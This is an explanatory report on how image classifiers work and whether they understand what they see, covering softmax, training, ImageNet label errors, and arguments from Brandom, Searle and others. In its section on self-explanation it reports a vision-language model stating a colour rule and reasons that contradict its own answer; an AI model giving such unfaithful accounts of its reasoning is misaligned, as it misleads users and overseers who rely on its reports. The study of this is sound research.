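# Do image classifiers understand what they see, and what follows if their decisions cannot be explained?

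## How an image classifier works, and two ways its decisions can go unexplained

An image classifier is a trained network that takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "ship". The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers a computer has tuned on a large collection of labelled photographs. The best classifiers are very good at recognition, which means they reliably give the right label to things of a kind, including things that were not in the collection. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. A plain classifier gives no reasons for its label, and the people who built it often cannot give them either.

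### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a color photograph of a cat, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, as 1,440,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. No single number shows that the photograph contains a cat. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a university course on computer vision, lists several difficulties in getting from these numbers to the word "cat". Every pixel changes when the camera moves, and the cat may be poorly lit, curled up or half hidden. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel is little help. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a lecture from a similar course, shows a portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, which are all the same numerical distance from the original.

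A network mostly computes weighted sums of the numbers. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. Stanford's CS231n course gives the example of a toy picture with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score, which uses different weights, is 437.9, so if the picture shows a cat, the network classifies it wrongly.

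A classifier with a single layer stops there. A deep network feeds the sums into further sums, layer after layer, with a simple nonlinear step in between. The philosopher Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the most common such step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. ReLU also lets each sum act as a small detector, called a unit or neuron, that stays at zero until the input pushes it higher. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Foundations of Computer Vision*, describe the layers geometrically, as a series of transformations that rearrange the data until its arrangement matches the labels.

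The last layer has one sum per label, and these sums are the label scores. They can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the photograph of the cat gets the scores 4, 2 and 1:

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
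| cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| ship | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| total | | 64.71 | 1 (before rounding) |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a label that scores two points higher than another is always about 7.4 times as probable. The 0.84 therefore puts the scores in a more convenient form but adds no evidence about the cat. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed labels, so this classifier would still return probabilities for cat, dog and ship if it were given a photograph of a teapot.

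### Where the weights come from

Krishna points out that there is no obvious procedure for recognising a cat, as there is for sorting a list of numbers. Lecture notes from the University of Central Florida describe an older method, in which programmers picked features that set a kitten apart, such as its eyes and whiskers, described them mathematically (whiskers are nearly horizontal lines), and wrote code to find them. Progress was slow, and the work had to start again for each new kind of object. But the program's decisions could be explained, because it answered "kitten" when it found features such as whiskers.

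Engineers train the network on examples instead of writing a rule by hand. They start with random weights, run labelled photographs through the network and measure how wrong it is. The usual measure, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. The network gave "cat" a probability of 0.84 for the photograph above, so the loss is 0.17. If the correct label were "ship", the loss would be 3.17. An untrained network gives all its labels roughly equal probabilities, so its loss starts at about 2.3 with ten labels and about 6.9 with a thousand.

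An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Torralba and colleagues show the effect of better weights using a tiny classifier that draws one line through a scatter of points. In one position the line misclassifies seven points, in another four, and in a third none. A large network draws boundaries in a similar way, but it uses millions or billions of weights, and its boundary between "cat" and everything else is far more crooked than a straight line.

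No one ever tells the network what a cat is. The label is a position in a list, and replacing the word "cat" with "item 17" would not change the training. A low loss on the training photographs doesn't prove much either. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned to reproduce randomly assigned labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them. Engineers therefore hold back test images that play no part in setting the weights, and only success on those images counts as recognition.

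### ImageNet and the main types of model

Most of the photographs in this research come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images organised by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest, begun in 2010, that made ImageNet the standard test. The contest uses 1,000 labels. Its 2012 edition, which researchers still use, has over a million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers collected the pictures from Flickr and search engines and had crowd workers check them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that these workers saw one proposed label per picture and judged only whether that object was there.

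That procedure left many errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list.

This report discusses three types of model. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the picture, applying the same detectors at every position. A channel is one of these detectors applied everywhere, and it counts as a unit. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and, at each layer, updates the numbers for every patch with a weighted mixture of the numbers for the others, working out the mixture afresh for each picture. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so users can ask it for reasons, but it has no fixed list of labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues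 (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that such models sometimes answer with a name outside the list even when they are given all thousand labels in the instructions and told to choose one.

Plain classifiers give no reasons for their labels, but they still name objects more accurately overall than models that can also discuss what is in an image. On the corrected labels, Volkov and colleagues measured 91.4% accuracy for EVA-02, a transformer-based classifier trained on ImageNet, and 77.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the three vision-language models they tested. Part of that lead comes from EVA-02's familiarity with patterns particular to ImageNet. On images with a single correct label where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%.

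### No reasons from the classifier, no reasons from its makers

People often confuse two complaints about image classifiers. The first is that a classifier cannot give a self-explanation, meaning reasons for a decision from the system that made it. The second is that people cannot give an outside explanation, meaning an account of the decision from those who study the system. A system is opaque when people cannot explain its decisions even with full access to its numbers.

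In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made black-and-white line drawings, coloured in a chosen share of each object's pixels, and asked vision-language models what colour the object was. They also asked each model to state its rule for what share of the pixels must be red before an apple counts as red.

A one-layer classifier could do this task with weights that count red pixels and a bias that sets the threshold at half. Given an apple that is 40% red, it would return "white". It couldn't give reasons for its answer, but anyone who read its weights could say exactly why it gave that answer and what would have changed it. Real one-layer classifiers are nearly as easy to read. The weights for a label have the same layout as the image, so one can print the weights for "cat" as a picture, which looks like a kind of blurred template.

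GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, is the opposite case. In one example it set its threshold at 50%, noted that the apple's pixels were mostly white, and answered "red". It gave reasons, but they lead to "white", so they cannot be what produced the answer. A faithful explanation, one that names what produced the decision, would have to come from somewhere else. The model broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a familiar colour. Nemitz and colleagues suspect that background knowledge, in this case that apples are red, influenced its answers, which fits the pattern of failures. That accounts for a tendency, but not for what happened inside the network to make it answer "red" for this particular drawing.

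Most deep classifiers have both problems at once. People can inspect every step of the calculation and still be unable to explain it, even when the calculation can be written in a simple form. Freeborn describes how a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, within each of which the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels. So for the cat on the sofa, an engineer could in principle write out 1,440,000 multipliers that give the cat score exactly. This account would be complete, but almost nobody would accept it as an explanation, since it doesn't refer to the ears or the sofa. It also wouldn't apply to a sufficiently different photograph, which would fall in another region with other multipliers, whereas the one-layer classifier uses the same template for every image. People want a description that they can understand and that holds across many pictures.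 Whether they can get one is partly an empirical question, and philosophers distinguish several kinds of opacity according to what the obstacle is.

### What there is to understand

The question "Does it understand?" is also incomplete unless we specify what is being understood. Someone who asks it about the photograph on the sofa may mean any of three things.

People who talk about understanding a picture of a cat may mean recognising the cat, which is the skill that test images measure. They may also mean understanding what a cat is, including that it is an animal, that it was once a kitten, and that it is related to a tiger but not to a china ornament. Or they may mean understanding why the image shows a cat, which involves connecting the label to the features that justify it, such as the ears and whiskers. It is possible to have one of these abilities without another. A zoologist blind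 from birth understands what a cat is but cannot recognise one in a photograph, and a small child can point to a cat long before being able to explain why it is one.

Recognition, as ImageNet measures it, is different from knowing what a cat is, and the dataset's own labels show this. Its thousand labels include "tabby", "tiger cat" and "tiger". WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, which overlaps with the definition of a tabby, and Kisel and colleagues found that many of the pictures labelled "tiger cat" show actual tigers. When they ran another image model over the training pictures with that label, it classed 23.8% of them as tigers, which they take as a fair estimate of the true share. The validation set also has tigers labelled as tiger cats. A network would therefore have to misclassify some tigers to get a perfect score on the original labels, and a lower score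 on these pictures might reflect a better grasp of cats.

The questions "why does this image show a cat?" and "why did the classifier answer 'cat'?" can also have different answers. If the network's cat score rose mainly because of a sofa in the picture, the sofa explains the decision but is no reason to think the picture contains a cat. An outside explanation of a correct answer can therefore reveal that the classifier got it right for a bad reason.

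Freeborn notes that people react to neural networks in two contradictory ways, wondering how they could do so well without understanding and how they could go so wrong with it. For image classifiers, the question is whether a network that reliably names what is in photographs understands any of what they show, and what people should conclude if nobody can explain its decisions. Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding requires the ability to give reasons, or whether being right repeatedly and in new cases is enough. Another part concerns the evidence about what classifiers respond to, since a network that recognizes cats by their shape has a stronger claim to understanding than one that relies on the sofas they sit on. People also disagree about whether our inability to explain a classifier's decisions counts against its understanding or only shows the limits of ours, and about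 how far anyone should rely on such a system in the meantime.

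## The case that sorting images is not understanding them

The most developed argument that a classifier does not understand what it sorts goes back to the 1950s, when the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what people have besides good eyesight when they report what they see. Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars, has since developed his answer into a general theory of concepts. On this theory, a device could name things as accurately as any person and still not understand what it was naming.

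### What the parrot lacks

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That's red" at exactly the things a person would call red. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’s Two-Ply Account of Observation*, says the parrot and the person share a reliable responsive disposition, a steady tendency to respond differently to different things. A photocell tuned to the right frequencies of light has one too. For Sellars, this disposition is only one of two abilities an observer needs to learn about the world by looking.

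The other is the ability to take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. A person who calls a ball red can infer that it is coloured and not green, and would accept "it's scarlet" as a justification. The parrot can do none of this, so its squawk means nothing to the parrot, though it may mean something to us. People usually just look and say "red", without reciting rules or reasoning first. The word still expresses a concept because they could draw conclusions from it or defend it if challenged.

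Sellars used a story to show that someone can be disposed to give a response without endorsing it. John works in a tie shop and reliably tells green ties from blue ones. Then the shop gets electric lights, and ties that John calls green turn out to be blue when he takes them outside. Under the lights he is still inclined to say "green", but he no longer endorses that response and learns to say "It looks green" instead. A classifier can give "green" a low probability, but that is a different kind of caution, because the low probability is itself the response to the pixels. John has the full response and doesn't endorse it because he knows the lights can make blue ties look green.

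In the lecture series *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) considers the reply that we can learn things from the parrot too, since if it squawks, there is probably something red nearby. He answers that we could learn the same from a photocell, because we are using only the correlation between the signal and red things. When a person says that the traffic light is red, we can also infer from what they said that the traffic facing it ought to stop.

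### Why a label is not yet a description

Brandom says that to classify things, in the broadest sense, is just to respond to them differently. Iron does this when it rusts in some places and not in others. If this were thinking, thinking would occur throughout the inanimate world, so a theory of concepts needs a stricter condition. The British empiricists required the response to be a conscious sensation, but then had difficulty explaining sensation in scientific terms. More recently, the philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor explained content by the information that a response reliably carries. Such a theory can exclude iron by counting only flexible systems that learn their responses, but it would then include trained networks.

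Brandom thinks learning is irrelevant, and gives an example in which a human does the classifying. You have a wand whose handle lights up if and only if you point it at something "grivey". You try it around the house and find that doorknobs and cats are grivey but windowshades and dogs are not. You can now apply the word perfectly, but you have no idea what you are saying about the cat when you call it grivey. Sellars held that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". Nothing follows from something being grivey, so the word is only a label.

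A label can become a description. Suppose you are clearing out an attic where every box has a red, yellow or green sticker. At first you know only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Then you learn that the owner put red on boxes to throw away, green on boxes to keep, and yellow on boxes that still need sorting. You could already tell the stickers apart, but now you also know what follows from each.

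The network's position is like that of the person with the wand, since its training would have gone the same way with "item 17" in place of "cat". For a plain classifier that returns "cat", the full argument is this:

1. To apply a concept to something, one must be able to tell, at least in practice, some of what follows from applying it, what this excludes and what would justify it.
2. A reliable responsive disposition does not include that ability, however accurate it is and however the system acquired it.
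3. A plain image classifier has only a reliable responsive disposition. It turns pixels into scores and draws no conclusion from them.
4. So a plain image classifier does not apply the concept of a cat to anything.
5. Understanding that a picture shows a cat requires applying the concept of a cat.
6. So a plain image classifier does not understand that a picture shows a cat.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. People who think understanding is an ability that comes in degrees will object to the first premise's requirement of reasoning. The third premise, about how classifiers work, seems plainly true at first. The scores are the last thing the network computes, so no later step infers "animal" from "cat", and "animal" isn't among ImageNet's thousand labels.

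Connecting a classifier to a device gives its labels effects without making them reasons for action. A cat flap, for example, could unlock whenever the probability of "cat" goes above 0.8. Brandom does count practical consequences, as in the attic, but he puts thermostats and land mines among the devices that merely respond, even though a thermostat switches on the heating. The red sticker in the attic is a reason to throw the box away, so it makes sense to ask whether it is a good one. Someone who found a red sticker on a box of wedding photographs would probably check with the owner first.

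Another objection is that a deep network detects simpler features on the way from pixels to "cat" and combines them. Brandom answers that a creature which learns to respond to combinations of features has only mastered compound labels. He borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's distinction between the circumstances in which it is right to use a word and the consequences of using it. Combining features makes the circumstances more elaborate but doesn't change the consequences.

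*Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (Richter, 2020) applies Brandom's distinction to machine learning, using an example from a programming textbook by John Guttag. A program that has seen a cobra and a rattlesnake might define a reptile as a cold-blooded, scaly, poisonous, legless animal that lays eggs. A boa constrictor is a reptile but is not poisonous and does not lay eggs, so those two conditions are dropped. The revised rule wrongly includes salmon and excludes alligators, so the condition that reptiles have no legs is dropped too. The final rule, scales and cold blood, covers all reptiles but still includes some other animals. Each change improves the sorting, but on Brandom's view even a perfect rule would add nothing to the program's understanding, because nothing yet follows from calling an animal a reptile.

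### Brandom's ladder

Describing is only the second of four levels of concept use that Brandom distinguishes, each of which requires the ones before it.

| Level | What the user of the concept can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | respond reliably to things of a kind | squawking "red" at red things |
| Describing | treat one classification as a reason for or against another | concluding from "red" that a thing is not green |
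| Forming compound sentences | consider a description without asserting it | "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer" |
| Forming complex predicates | pick out a pattern that sentences share | "admires himself", from "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau" |

Someone who understands the sentence about the biscuit can think about what would follow if the light were on without believing that it is on, so they don't rush to the drawer or object that the light is off. The last level matters because "Kant admired Rousseau" contains the same verb as the other two sentences but doesn't describe anyone admiring himself. Brandom credits the logician Gottlob Frege with discovering concepts of this kind, and notes that even simple mathematics depends on them.

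Brandom intends the order as a matter of logic. He uses it to say what would count as using a concept, and leaves psychologists and engineers to find out how people or machines might do it. A plain classifier is on the lowest level, with the photocell. Brandom complains that researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence tend to overestimate the level their subjects have reached, but he treats whether a computer could reach a higher level as an open question about what abilities engineers can build.

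### Symbols without meaning

John Searle, another American philosopher, gave a different argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that would apply even to a machine that drew conclusions. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for choosing which shapes to hand out in response to others. By following the rules, he produces answers that people outside take for those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks in the room, so the program can't be enough to make the computer understand either.

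Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. This is something like the inference that the parrot cannot make. An engineer might hope to satisfy Brandom by adding facts to a classifier, so that "cat" led to "animal" and "has a heart", but Searle would regard this as only a longer rulebook.

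The usual reply is that a system that sees has more than symbols. Searle calls this the robot reply. If the computer were put in a robot with a television camera and arms, the reply goes, its symbols would be connected with the things they stand for. Searle answers by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols the person sends out move the arms, but the person doesn't know this and only has more shapes to match. The same answer applies to image classifiers, which receive only numbers. A clerk could do all the multiplications by hand without knowing that the numbers came from a photograph of a cat.

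The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects responses to Searle's argument. Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbol and world, not that every link is wrong. Fodor admitted, though, that nobody knew which link was the right one. The philosopher Tim Crane thought that symbols in the room might begin to have meaning once the outside world affected it, and added that this concedes Searle's main point, that thinking is more than handling symbols. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, also wanted symbols to be grounded in sensing and acting, but later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

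Other critics accept Searle's verdict on Schank's program but deny that it extends to neural networks. Paul and Patricia Churchland, and separately Andy Clark, argued that networks compute in a way much closer to the brain's. According to the Churchlands, no single neuron understands English, though the whole brain does. Searle had already imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The man only operates the plumbing, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument no longer depends on what he knows. It depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. Someone who thinks a large enough network might understand has no reason to share that intuition.

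The Chinese room argument is therefore weaker against image classifiers than against the program it was designed for. But adding a camera does little to answer Brandom. The parrot and the photocell both have good causal contact with red things, yet Brandom uses the parrot as an example of something that doesn't grasp the concept of red. Causal contact also doesn't settle what a label stands for. A network trained on ImageNet's "tiger cat" pictures, many of which show tigers, is causally connected to both tigers and tiger cats. Dretske and Fodor hoped to explain which causal connections give a symbol its content. For Brandom, no such explanation could be enough, because it would leave out what follows from the label.

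### Infants, pigeons and a parrot that counted

If concepts require reasoning, babies and most animals would seem to have none, and many people find that harder to believe than the claim about classifiers. The problem is partly one of wording, since Brandom has no objection to calling labels a simple kind of concept that infants, animals and even some computer programs can have, as long as nobody then credits them with everything that describing involves. He also thinks animals have more than labels. An orangutan looking for food is directed at the things in its world in a skilful, practical way, but he finds the most basic form of this directedness in a radar-guided missile too. He says that children plainly start reasoning at some point and that we don't yet know which animals do.

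Searle attributes mental states to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they have eyes and skin and are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. He would also attribute them to a robot that behaved like a person, until he learned that a program accounted for its behaviour.

The closest animal equivalent of an image classifier is probably a group of pigeons that learned in the 1970s to tell photographs with trees in them from photographs without. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, recalls that two critics, Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, responded that someone can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of car engine parts by their shape without having any idea what a distributor is. Nelson accepts this point and, for the sake of argument, Brandom's standard, but argues that at least one parrot met that standard.

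Alex was an African grey parrot who worked with the psychologist Irene Pepperberg for thirty years. He learned names for more than fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes, and could name the shape and then the colour of the same object. Nelson grants that this wouldn't convince an inferentialist, a follower of Brandom's approach. It shows that Alex could apply two labels to one object, but not that he took either label to imply or exclude anything.

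Nelson puts more weight on number. Frege had observed that if someone hands you a pack of cards and asks "How many?", you can't answer until you know whether to count cards, packs or points. So to answer "How many blue blocks?", Alex had to connect a number with the kind of thing he was counting. He labelled sets of up to six objects with 78.9% accuracy. He also added objects hidden under two cups, without specific training for this, and scored 84.3% on the first trials, though he kept answering "six" to five plus zero.

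Pepperberg's most telling test reversed the task. She showed Alex a mixed collection of objects and asked questions such as "What colour is five?" He had to find the set of five and name its colour, and he got 87.9% right. When there was no set of five, he began to answer "none", which nobody had directly taught him to do. Some children can say how many marbles there are but can't hand over that number when asked. By Brandom's standard, they can apply the label but don't know what follows from it. Nelson argues that Alex could both name the number of objects in a set and find the set that matched a given number.

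An inferentialist can question the evidence or say that it isn't enough. The standard worry is that Alex was like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was watching for the questioner to relax. Nelson replies that Alex spoke his answers, so he couldn't rely on a cue to stop tapping, and that Pepperberg mixed different types of question and had people who couldn't see the objects listen to his replies. Some doubt remains because not all the trials were fully blind, but the questioner's posture alone is unlikely to explain so many different answers.

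The other response is that Alex grasped too few connections to count as having the concepts. Nelson is right that this needs a threshold other than "as many as an adult human", and Brandom himself says that conceptual ability isn't all or nothing. A better reply is that Alex had to look to say what colour five is, and what he saw settled the answer. He didn't have to infer one description from another, or give up an answer because it conflicted with something else he had said. The tests make it very hard to treat parrots and photocells alike, but they don't show that Alex played the game of reasons.

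None of this helps the case for the plain classifier, which takes only a picture and so cannot be asked what colour five is. But a network that takes questions as well as pictures could pass the same test, and anyone who credits Alex with concepts because of his answers would have to credit the network too, or explain what more Alex had. Models that also give reasons in words raise the harder problem of whether those reasons are faithful to how the model reached its answer.

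### Similar dog breeds and inferences between labels

A classifier's labels are less isolated than the wand's "grivey". A network that has learned to tell dog breeds apart will usually give a picture of a husky a fairly high score for "malamute" and a very low one for "teapot". It has learned something about how the labels are related, and one might take this for the beginning of a space of implications.

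Similarity, however, is the wrong sort of relation, because it runs both ways and implication often runs only one way. Richter explains Brandom's account of implication with a donkey called Pedro. "Pedro is a donkey" implies "Pedro is a mammal" because being a donkey rules out everything that being a mammal rules out, such as being an invertebrate. The reverse fails because being a donkey also rules out being a horse, and being a mammal does not. In general, p implies q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. Huskies and malamutes look alike, but "this is a purebred husky" rules out "this is a malamute" instead of implying it.

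Softmax makes the labels compete for probability, but this does not supply the exclusions needed, because it treats all labels as rivals, even overlapping ones such as "tabby" and "tiger cat". By Brandom's test, one label implies another only if everything that rules out the second also rules out the first. If every label excludes every other, no label can imply another. For example, "husky" rules out "malamute" but not itself, so "husky" does not imply "malamute", and the same reasoning applies to any other pair. These exclusions come from the engineers' choice of softmax and would be the same whatever the labels meant.

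Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, looks for inferential relations inside the network instead. On Räz's deliberately undemanding account, having a concept is a matter of abilities and doesn't require consciousness. Having the concept of a cat partly involves representing some of its connections with other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network that has to recognise both cats and dogs may develop fur and paw detectors that it uses for both. In one experiment, a network that had learned to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" had developed a detector for airplanes. Räz takes such shared features as evidence that networks represent some inferential relations that nobody built in.

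This is a better candidate than similarity. A person who sees an airplane might infer that the place may well be a hangar, and the network's airplane detector raises its score for "hangar". Räz is cautious about how much this proves, because researchers identify such detectors from the image regions that activate them, and the same region could be an airplane or just a tube with wings. Brandom illustrates a related point about pictures with a park sign that showed a Scottish terrier crossed out. His young son wanted to know whether it banned Scotties, dogs, pets or all animals, and he couldn't tell from the picture.

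Even if the detector does respond to airplanes as such, an inferentialist will say that its response is just part of the circumstances in which the network returns "hangar", and that combining labels only produces another label. A person who takes the airplane as a reason to answer "hangar" will reconsider on learning that it is painted on a wall. In the network, the detector's output adds to a sum, and if that makes the answer wrong, the engineers notice the error and retrain the network.

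That reply works less well than the one about dog breeds. Brandom describes the grasp of inferences as practical know-how, and a network has at least a rudimentary version of it if detecting one thing reliably raises or lowers the right scores for others. To deny that such a network understands, the inferentialist has to rely on the other part of the theory, that a reasoner takes responsibility for a claim and answers to other people for it. A plain classifier doesn't do that. But someone who thinks that understanding a picture is mainly a matter of getting its contents right may wonder why understanding should require it.

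## The case that classifiers understand in part

Many philosophers treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and that people show by doing something well, and they do not require someone who understands to take responsibility for anything. Catherine Elgin holds that understanding physics involves a capacity to operate successfully, so it is not mainly a matter of knowing physical truths. Henk de Regt holds that scientific understanding is mainly the ability to perform a difficult task, and that knowing the answer to a difficult question matters less. If they are right, a classifier could understand a little.

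Daniel Wilkenfeld adds that it matters how the ability is stored. Some of his logic students memorise a proof of De Morgan's laws (which relate "and", "or" and "not") as a list of 20 or 30 steps, and a student who forgets one step can't continue. Wilkenfeld remembers only some basic facts and rules, but he can use them to rebuild the proof and fix mistakes along the way. In his view, people understand something better when they can generate more useful information from a smaller, accurate representation of it.

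### Three signs of understanding

In 2023 Tamir and Shech drew on these philosophers to propose three signs of understanding that researchers can look for in a neural network. They start with a child who can identify every cat in the neighbourhood. If the child can't identify a new cat, the child had probably just memorised the others. A child who gets new cats right is reliable, and one who can also identify cartoon cats and big cats understands better still. Tamir and Shech call this wider ability robustness, though engineers more often use that word to mean that a network's answers stay the same when someone alters an image. The child understands how to identify cats, which is less than understanding what a cat is.

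The first sign of understanding is reliable and robust performance. Accuracy on held-out test images measures a network's reliability, and the less retraining the network needs for a new task, the more robust it is. Engineers often replace the last layer of a trained classifier and train it for other labels, which can take far less data than training a new network from scratch.

The second sign is that the system represents only the information relevant to the task. A child who is confused when a cat wears a new collar, or sits on a countertop instead of a sofa, has not learned what to ignore.

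The third sign is a well-structured representation, like that of a driver who has learned a city's map instead of memorising a list of directions for every trip. Both kinds of driver know only relevant things, but the one with the lists has to remember the same stretches of road many times over, and is stuck when a road closes, while the one who knows the map can find another route.

To check for the second sign in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the pixels and the scores, Tamir and Shech use a method from information theory called the information bottleneck. Let x be the image, y its label and h the numbers in the layer. H(y|h) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know h. I(x;h), the mutual information, is how much h tells us about the image. A good layer keeps both low, so it minimises

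H(y|h) + β · I(x;h)

where β sets the penalty for keeping information. Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and that half of each were taken on a sofa and half on a lawn. If we ignore everything else in the pictures, the animal and the background are worth one bit each, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With β at 0.5, the totals are:

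| What the layer keeps | Uncertainty about the label | Information about the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| animal only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| background only | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The layer that keeps only the animal scores highest. But if all the cats were on sofas and all the dogs on lawns, the background would predict the label just as well, and a layer that kept only the background would also score 0.5. Under the formula, a layer scores well by keeping whatever predicts the labels in one collection. That can be a shortcut, a cue that works in the training images but is not part of what the label means.

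Real networks show some of this selectivity. Achille and Soatto trained networks with an explicit penalty on surplus information and covered parts of the images with irrelevant objects. As they raised the penalty, the layers kept less information about these objects while accuracy approached its best. This information is hard to measure, however. A layer is normally an exact function of the image, so the mutual information between them is infinite or constant unless researchers add noise or sort the values into bins. Binning can create misleading patterns. Saxe and colleagues traced one early report of compression to the particular nonlinear function used in the networks, although they found that networks compressed irrelevant features they had added to the inputs.

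Researchers look for the third sign in how a layer arranges the images. If pictures with the same label land close together and far from the others, a small disturbance will not move a picture of a cat in among the dogs. Goldfeld and colleagues found that such clusters formed during training as the layers compressed the images. In some networks that generate pictures of chairs, separate internal numbers control the chair's size, leg style and angle of view, so one can change while the others stay fixed.

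Tamir and Shech treat these signs as evidence of understanding that could mislead, not as a definition of it. They leave open whether any of the signs is necessary and whether all three together would be enough. They also don't claim that any existing network understands, partly because understanding may require a mind. They mainly use the signs to make comparisons. For example, a gate that should open only for cats could be operated by a person, a heat sensor tuned to the warmth of a cat, or a trained network. A cat-sized dog would fool the sensor but might not fool the network, whose layers separate cats from dogs and ignore much that is irrelevant. The network is therefore closer than the sensor to the person's understanding, though still far from it.

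### How layers abstract

Empiricist philosophers, who thought that all our ideas come from experience, had trouble explaining how anyone could form such a representation. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once." George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume thought we reason about triangles by letting particular ones stand for the rest, but Hume admitted he couldn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples, and called this ability magical. Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that deep convolutional networks carry out a form of abstraction that removes much of the mystery.

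Recognizing a cat is difficult because a cat facing the camera can look more like a dog facing the camera than like the same cat from behind. Engineers call size, position and rotation nuisance variables because they cause this problem for almost every kind of object. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues picture all the possible appearances of cats as a sheet of paper, crumpled into a ball with the sheets for dogs and chairs. Each layer of the network unfolds the sheets a little, until a simple boundary can separate them. In Buckner's interpretation, Locke's general idea of a triangle is like a whole unfolded sheet. It covers equilateral and scalene triangles without being an impossible picture of one triangle that is both.

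Convolution and pooling account for most of a classifier's tolerance to changes in an object's position. Pooling summarises a detector's results from neighbouring positions. Suppose a detector for vertical edges returns 0, 7, 0 and 1 at four neighbouring positions. Max-pooling passes on only the largest number, 7. If the cat moves by a pixel and the 7 shifts to another of the four positions, the next layer still receives 7. One round of pooling handles only a tiny shift, but the effect builds up over the layers. If each round halves the width and height of the grid, five rounds reduce a block of 32 by 32 pixels to one position.

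A change of pose is harder to handle, because turning the cat's head also changes the angles of the edges. In training, the network can learn separate detectors for an ear at several angles, without anyone specifying the angles. A later unit that takes the strongest response from these detectors will react to the ear at any of those angles.

Edge detection also removes some effects of lighting. In the simplest case, a detector subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour. If the values are 50 and 90, the result is 40, and it is still 40 if a lamp adds 30 to both. But doubling the light doubles the difference to 80. The network has to learn to handle such changes by training on photographs taken in different light.

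"Discard" is slightly too strong a word for how these networks treat position and pose. Buckner cites a 2016 analysis by Hong and colleagues which found that information about these variables was most accessible in the deepest layers. A deep layer can't contain more information about a cat's position than the pixels it was computed from, but it can hold that information in a form that is easier to extract. This complicates the second of Tamir and Shech's signs, because a network that isn't explicitly penalised for keeping position information may recognise cats in any position by separating position from identity, without discarding it.

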